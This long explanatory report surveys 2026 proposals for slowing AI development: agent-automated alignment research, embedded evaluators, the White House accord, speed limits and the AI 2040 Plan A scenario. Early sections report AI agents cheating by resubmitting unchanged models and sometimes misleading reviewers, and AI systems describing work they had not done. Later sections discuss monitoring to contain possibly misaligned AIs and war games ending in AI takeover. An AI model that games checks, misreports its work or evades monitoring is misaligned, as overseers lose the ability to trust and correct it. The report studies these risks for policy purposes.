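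Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 tries, some of which were probably lucky. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better over 30 runs than agents that chose their own direction did over another 30.

Much of the agents' work was tuning published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic technique from the literature. In a single trial without the literature survey, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They might do much worse on a problem that nobody has studied.

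In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could only create training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one, which used around 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. But the agent had been optimising for that audit, and the early version had already had some alignment training, so the result is weak evidence that an agent could replace the rest of Anthropic's process.

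A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The rate is reassuringly low, but it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, and these agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

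The biggest question is whether work on harder problems can go as fast. A half-hour training run gives quick feedback, but if a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, five agents each running one trial at a time would need 90 days for 150 trials. Chen and colleagues worry that such delays will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. In such cases, time is the limiting factor, and smarter agents can shorten the wait only by predicting which experiments are worth running.

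### Can AI tell which safety research is worth doing?

Chen's agents could use tests to check whether they were succeeding. Much of safety research has no such tests, so someone has to judge which projects are promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make this judgment.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, based mostly on real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear,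 which left 92 pairs.

A model has to pick the proposal that the confident researcher preferred. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most of the others did about as well as guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated a score of 77% for human researchers by comparing the preferred proposals with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more informative, but part of it may be easy to close. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When they weren't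 shown the question, they did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs.

The 77% also overstates how good human judgement usually is. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time on proposals for the same question. The test therefore shows that models often miss what confident researchers agree on. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results, so the researchers could also be wrong.

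Being good at other work doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance here. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap.

Other tests also suggest that people still need to check AI research closely. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems each, according to Inc. Russia. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because a system described work that it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. However, it also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

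Results are similar for more everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's own biology tests of Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found that the model overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A research assistant with that fault could fill an extra year with unimportant projects.

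### Before, during or after automation

The 2023 letter called for using the extra time early, before AI could do much AI research, and some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" still want a negotiated slowdown as soon as possible. The best argument for slowing down early is that better AI can't do much to speed up some work, such as negotiating treaties or running long experiments.

*The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, takes the opposite view of the early stage. It argues that Anthropic's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and makes staying close to the frontier perhaps the company's top priority until AI can automate much research. Bowman also wanted alignment training for the first such systems to be largely solved by then. The argument for staying close to the frontier is sound for failures that only the newest models show. It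 also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company sells frontier models. It is weaker if Amodei is right that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", because researchers could then learn a great deal from them before anyone trained a successor.

Amodei recommends slowing down during automation, which he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". His proposed speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so they would apply while people still do part of the research. "Pacing the Frontier" addresses the same stage but calls only for the ability to slow down.

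Others would save most of the extra time for late in AI development. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The compromise in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* puts the delay between human-level AI and superintelligence. The *AI 2040* scenario from Kokotajlo's group sets aside years for alignment when very capable AI already exists.

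On present evidence, slowing down during automation looks like the best choice. AI agents are already useful for problems with clear tests, and people can still check much of what they produce. Waiting until the last stage to slow down could bring far greater benefits, but only if people can trust research they can no longer judge for themselves. The TASTE results don't yet support that much trust.

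The most valuable use of the time would therefore be to find out how far people can rely on research done by AI. For example, companies could plant errors in alignment studies and measure how often human and AI reviewers catch them, or give agents problems whose answers researchers already know but have never published. If reviewers missed many of the errors, a company would know not to hand harder work to AI yet. A later delay would become much more attractive if they caught nearly all of them.

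These checks would need to start soon, since in August AI was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision.

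## What have companies and the US government committed to?

Most of what companies and the US government promised in 2026 is not legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, six companies signed an accord at the White House, and President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government early access to new models. None of these measures limits how fast AI may improve. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to build the next one, but it could drop that rule, as it dropped its earlier commitments to pause.

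A voluntary promise is still useful if outsiders can see whether the company keeps it, so the evaluators are more important than they may seem.

### Amodei's September plan

In his 12 September essay, Amodei proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He also proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. He doesn't insist on this order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

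Anthropic made a binding commitment only on the evaluators. This was a practical place to start because a company can't make a believable promise to slow down unless it can show others what it is doing. Publishing more reports doesn't solve this. Anthropic's reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

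Coordination between companies depends on what rivals do and on the law. Because legislation is slow, Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

Sam Altman made an equally broad matching pledge, promising to give independent evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI's systems, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything in that reply.

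### What an embedded evaluator does

Outside testers usually get access to a model for a limited time and report how it behaves. Embedded evaluators work in the company's offices, follow models through training, read internal records and talk to staff. This lets them check things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as whether the company ran the safety checks it described or whether a training task rewarded cheating. Under Amodei's plan, they would also report incidents.

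Anthropic compares the independent evaluators working inside the company to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous practices before they harm the public, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

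The biggest difference between bank examiners and AI evaluators is authority. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and their regulator can order the bank to change. AI evaluators have access only because the company allows it, and all they can do about a problem is publish it. Being able to publish is one advantage they have over bank examiners, who have to keep most of their findings confidential.

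METR's team at Anthropic is also small compared with those that supervise large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of examined procedures behind them. METR has six people at Anthropic, about one for every 880 employees and one for every 5,000 AI agents working on the company's main research platform.

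Evaluators will need AI to read that much material, but relying on AI has already caused problems. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents' reports often missed key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand.

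### What Anthropic has granted

On 15 October Anthropic announced that the six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it.

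Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, but METR can tell the public whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Pressure may have influenced these terms, as Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

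METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company they assess. The consultancy Accenture does not seem to meet the independence requirement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture would risk a valuable commercial relationship if it published a damaging report. A group of evaluators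 has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

The redaction rule is also weaker than it sounds, because even a narrow category can cover the most important evidence. If a new training method caused a dangerous speedup, for example, the best evidence would also be a trade secret. In METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, outsiders could not have made the assessment without access to Anthropic's internal data.

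### What OpenAI has granted

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a second project on monitoring still under negotiation |
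| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the project, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. They can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts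 Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

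OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired consider the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three may well have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw the process from inside the company.

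The critics are right that a project of a few weeks or months, with a fixed scope and a list of approved contacts, doesn't fulfill the promise of employee-like access. The research could still be valuable, particularly Apollo's attempt to find out whether training rewards models for subverting their developers.

### The November outline for legislation

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a US law on frontier AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises what each would require:

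- **Risk assessment:** companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally.
- **Testing and auditing:** independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier developer would have to give them employee-like access.
- **Speed limits:** a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
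- **Pacing:** companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

A speed limit sets a fixed delay whether or not anything is wrong, while pacing lasts until the company meets the threshold.

The testing principle goes back to Amodei's June essay, which took the US aviation regulator as its model. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026) describes mandatory outside tests for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

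Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also argues that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that risk reports and audits will be very effective. A company determined to get around a reporting requirement could follow its wording and still reveal little.

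California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is an early test of that worry. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for it that is separate from the company's own safety policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that even Anthropic will give the state one document and work from another.

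Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### How would a speed limit work?

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company must wait before using a new model to build its successors. With a 14-day wait, it could complete at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce that maximum to between four and six. The rule doesn't directly limit how capable the models may be, or how much a company gains in each round.

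How much progress a company loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model would double the speed of research, a company that carries on with its old model for 14 days does only what the new one would have done in seven, so it loses seven days of progress. If the new model would speed up research by only 10%, the company loses a little over one day. The rule therefore delays a company most when a model brings a sudden acceleration, which is when extra time to examine the model would be most useful.

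Several definitions would decide whether such a law worked:

- **Which models start the clock.** Anthropic's own rule covers any model that advances the frontier. If a law ignored small upgrades, a company could make a series of them that together amounted to a large one.
- **When the clock starts.** Anthropic counts from the end of training. Unless a law also covered unfinished versions, a company could put one to work while training continued.
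- **Which uses count.** Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work, so a company under a similar law could relabel capability research to get around it.
- **Whether assistance counts.** Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes a ban on using the new model to enhance later ones at all. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, citing Politico, describes a ban on models improving their abilities autonomously. The narrower ban would do little at present, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them.

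Computer records can show which model ran on which day, so an embedded evaluator could check the dates fairly easily, but the purpose of each job is much harder to check.

A waiting period may also target the wrong risk. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, argues that the real danger is AI controlling the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. It warns against treating the use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice, as dangerous in itself. A company could wait 90 days and then hand all its research over to the new model. To prevent that, a law would also need to limit how much research AI does without close human supervision. Anthropic already publishes a figure for this.

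### What Anthropic says it has already done

Anthropic's 14-day rule is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. A longer wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if its rivals didn't wait too, but a 14-day wait makes little difference to a company that takes months to develop a new model.

Anthropic's more expensive step is to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety progress by January. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It plans to move another 100 employees to safety-related work. It has also delayed full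 internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. The real loss is probably smaller, because the company can keep improving its methods and existing models during the pause.

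Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which makes the claim more credible because false statements to investors carry legal risk. But the delay isn't binding, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

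Products that were already finished weren't much affected. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text is one page long and provides for four layers of control:

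1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everything and receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

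The accord isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and almost like a constitution, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. The lack of Microsoft's signature is a significant gap because the company develops AI models and runs data centres for other developers.

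Each signatory can choose its own auditor and methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company that invited a team in for a year and one that hired a consultant for a week could both say they had complied. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already says its four assessors support its commitments under the accord. thezvi observes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge.

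The accord could still have an effect later, because it allows for the possibility that its measures will become law, and companies will find it harder to call a rule unworkable once they have said they already follow it. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days.

### The planned standards body

A common standard could close some of these gaps. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They are modelling it on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

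The fullest account comes from a Chinese news report by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information. It says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted to build a framework with the government. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

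SAFA could start work at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners haven't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the planners think the Center has too few resources.

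FINRA has powers that SAFA would lack. The law requires most American stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator supervises it. A developer that disliked SAFA's standards could choose not to join. The planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's rules could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

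The opposite worry is that SAFA could become too powerful. Three leading companies would help decide which models need evaluation and who may evaluate them, and they could set requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which would presumably need accreditation from SAFA.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

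Competition law is an obstacle to the most important part of Amodei's plan, an agreement between companies on pace. The September essay says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no stronger model for six months, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to withhold better products. Customers who sued and won could recover three times their damages.

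Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Judges are generally more tolerant of shared technical standards, so developers can probably agree on how to test a model or report an incident. Agreeing on when to train the next model is much riskier, and doing so through SAFA would not by itself make it legal.

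Congress could remove most of this antitrust problem by requiring a 60-day wait, because each company would then be obeying the law and would need no agreement with its rivals. This is a good reason to put limits on the pace of AI development in legislation, whether or not companies would keep a voluntary promise. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but a broad exemption might protect a cartel.

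### Government access before release

Trump's executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the US government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A consultant cited in PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says Trump put off signing the stricter version after industry objections, including from former White House adviser David Sacks. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) still sees the order as a shift towards caution by an administration that began by scrapping its predecessor's AI rules.

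Thirty days may be enough to find and fix some of the software flaws that a new model could exploit. But it is a short time for assessing alignment, given that Apollo has four months for its work at OpenAI. The order also does little about automated AI research, because a company can use a model internally for months before planning a release.

The framework for carrying out the order is confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what happens to a developer that refuses access. In September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

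### Who is bound, and by what

| Commitment | Who is bound | How outsiders can check it | What happens on breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic, by its own promise | METR publishes findings, with redactions | METR can report it, but no known penalty |
| Employee-level access at OpenAI | OpenAI, by Altman's promise | Four assessors publish within agreed limits | Public criticism |
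| 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next | Anthropic, by its own rule | No published outside check so far | No known penalty |
| Delay in pre-training until January | Anthropic, by its own decision | Only through its prospectus and statements | Legal risk if it misled investors, but none for ending the delay |
| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | An external auditor that each company chooses | No legal penalty |
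| 30 days of government access before release | No developer, since the order only encourages it | Outsiders can't, because the framework is confidential | Unknown |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Nobody yet | Accredited auditors, if the plan goes ahead | Undecided |
| Amodei's five principles | Nobody unless Congress acts | Independent tests and embedded evaluators | The government could block a model |
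| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers, by law | Published frameworks and incident reports to the state | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

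## How would an international slowdown work?

An international slowdown would require the United States and China to agree on how fast AI may improve, check each other's compliance, and have a credible response to cheating. The most detailed plan is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and five colleagues published in July 2026. In their scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029, and people build superintelligence in 2040, about ten years later than they would have without the deal.

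Plan A recommends what governments should do and tries to forecast what would happen if they followed its main recommendations. According to 80,000 Hours, the team behind it sees only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if they did, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. He still considers the plan a big improvement, because he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. If the risk is 50% without a deal and 15% with one, raising the chance of a deal by 10 percentage points would cut the overall risk by 3.5 points. That could justify a lot of work on the plan even though it probably won't be adopted.

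### The four principles

Kokotajlo considers buying time the most important principle. Governments would ban intelligence explosions. Companies could keep training better models, but only up to a capability ceiling, which the United States and China would raise together.

The plan also calls for total research transparency. Companies would publish the activity logs of the data centres where they train models, so anyone could see the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Activity in data centres that serve customers would stay private. Companies would keep the models' weights secret so terrorists couldn't strip out the safeguards. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea because people could learn which developments are dangerous and stop them.

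Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed, because a company could do a lot between monthly inspections, and a few inspectors might mistake dangerous capability work for harmless alignment research. If the logs were public, rival companies and foreign governments would also look for problems. He thinks transparency is probably the part of the plan governments are least likely to adopt.

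Spreading AI widely follows mostly from the first two principles. If progress is slower and research is public, companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders, so a six-month lead no longer gives one company or president an army of AIs that nobody else can match.

The last principle is to keep progress reversible. Countries would go on building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed they could race much faster than before. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and, with the extra chips, only a month away in 2033. To prevent this, each side would be able to destroy the chips that the other had installed since the deal. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction, and they suggest two ways to do it:

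- New chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country.
- The United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country could seize the other's data centres without attacking its home territory. The operators would presumably destroy the chips before they lost them.

The authors would use both methods, since a government might suspect a hidden flaw in the codes.

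### From 2029 to 2040

The scenario begins with AI as the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election. After the deal in 2029, the two countries stop new training for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. Without the deal, companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030. Instead, capability rises gradually until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. The countries then hold it at that level.

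Even with the slowdown, the US economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and robots and making companies trade permits for them. The proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend.

Meanwhile, a huge number of expert-level AIs would work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how people would stay in control of AIs that might not be fully aligned. Data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams would keep trying to break the security. These measures couldn't contain a superintelligence, so nobody would build one yet.

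Around 2040, researchers become confident that the AIs are aligned. Governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. If alignment took longer, the pause could continue.

### How the authors compare the alternatives

The authors also wrote short scenarios for four other plans that an American president might choose:

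| Plan | What the United States does | Main danger, in the authors' view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China and develops AI slowly | Regulators approve a dangerous model, or the deal breaks down |
| B | Gives up part of its lead for safety and sabotages Chinese AI | Conflict with China, and still too little time |
| C | Gives up part of its lead for safety | A few months is too short to solve alignment |
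| D | Lets its companies race | People lose control of AI, or a few people gain control of everyone else |
| S | Joins a global shutdown of new AI development | The shutdown eventually collapses, or a secret project gets ahead |

Plans B, C and D can all start with negotiations. In the short scenarios for these plans, the negotiations fail because the United States won't let China check whether Americans are keeping their side of the deal.

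As proposed, Plan S would ban the creation of new AI models but let people keep using existing ones and even build data centres to run them. Kokotajlo thinks that over the next 20 years, today's models alone would change society about as much as the internet did.

### Scenario scrutiny

The authors chose a story over an ordinary policy paper because they believe in what they call scenario scrutiny, which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it could plausibly succeed, including how companies and rival countries would react. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail this test.

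Suppose governments adopt a rule to stop AI development if a model fails a safety test. Anyone writing a scenario about this rule has to decide who runs the test, what counts as failure, what the company does next, and whether China stops too. If the scenario works only when China stops for no reason, the policy is incomplete.

The group also uses its war games to test plans. In about ten of them, the United States and China began with an informal agreement to do something like Plan A. These games went much better on average than those that began with a race, but some still ended badly. In about two of them, the players limited compute without making research transparent. The players made little progress on alignment, a new US administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, researchers solved alignment but the American president became a dictator and divided the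 world with Xi Jinping. Ten games are too few to estimate how often a deal would fail, but they exposed a weakness in relying on compute limits alone.

The main weakness of scenario scrutiny is that a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If a plan has ten necessary steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has only an 11% chance. Plan A also assumes that the United States makes good decisions, though it is meant to show other countries behaving realistically.

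According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario, objects that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo accepts that the group could have been clearer. For example, the group recommends a citizens' dividend, but the scenario's dividend pays foreigners less than Americans because the group thought that was what would happen.

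### The case for a global halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants something closer to Plan S. Its 2025 report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development anywhere in the world. Governments would then use this ability to halt progress towards superintelligence until people could build it safely. MIRI rejects light regulation, an American national project to win the race, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, because it considers all three too likely to end in catastrophe.

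MIRI's researchers accept that a halt would have serious drawbacks. People would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Secrets could leak during inspections, and governments might abuse their new powers. The researchers still think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

The two groups disagree partly about how long alignment will take and who can do the work. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks they might with help from a billion trustworthy, human-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as humans. Someone who thinks expert-level AIs would be too dangerous to use, or that people couldn't judge their research, has good reason to prefer a much longer halt.

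People also disagree about how long an agreement could last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before they broke down, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish the work within a decade or two. In a comment on Zvi's post, a member of the Plan A team estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040.

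If the risk were the same every year from 2029, it would be about 6% a year. At that rate, a deal would have a 21% chance of lasting 25 years and a 4% chance of lasting 50. A halt that needed 50 years would then very likely end too soon. But the yearly risk might be lower for a halt, since a simple ban is easier to understand and check than a moving ceiling. It might also fall over time as countries got used to the rules. Kokotajlo says he might support Plan S if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades.

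A secret project is a bigger problem for a halt than for Plan A, because it would eventually get ahead if everyone else stopped. Under Plan A, the public projects can speed up enough to stay ahead. This only partly solves the problem, because the secret project would probably copy much of their work and speed up too.

Governments can start before they settle this disagreement, because Plan A begins with a six-month halt to new training and so also requires most of MIRI's off switch.

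### What could inspectors count?

Inspectors would begin with chips. In the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers describe compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because developers can't build frontier AI without it. Chips are also much easier to count than ideas. Verification could go through these steps:

1. Inspectors control the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors at the factories would make sure that every chip went to a licensed customer.
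2. Governments find the chips that already exist. Large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records can help trace the rest. The Plan A team thinks this would account for 98.5% of them.
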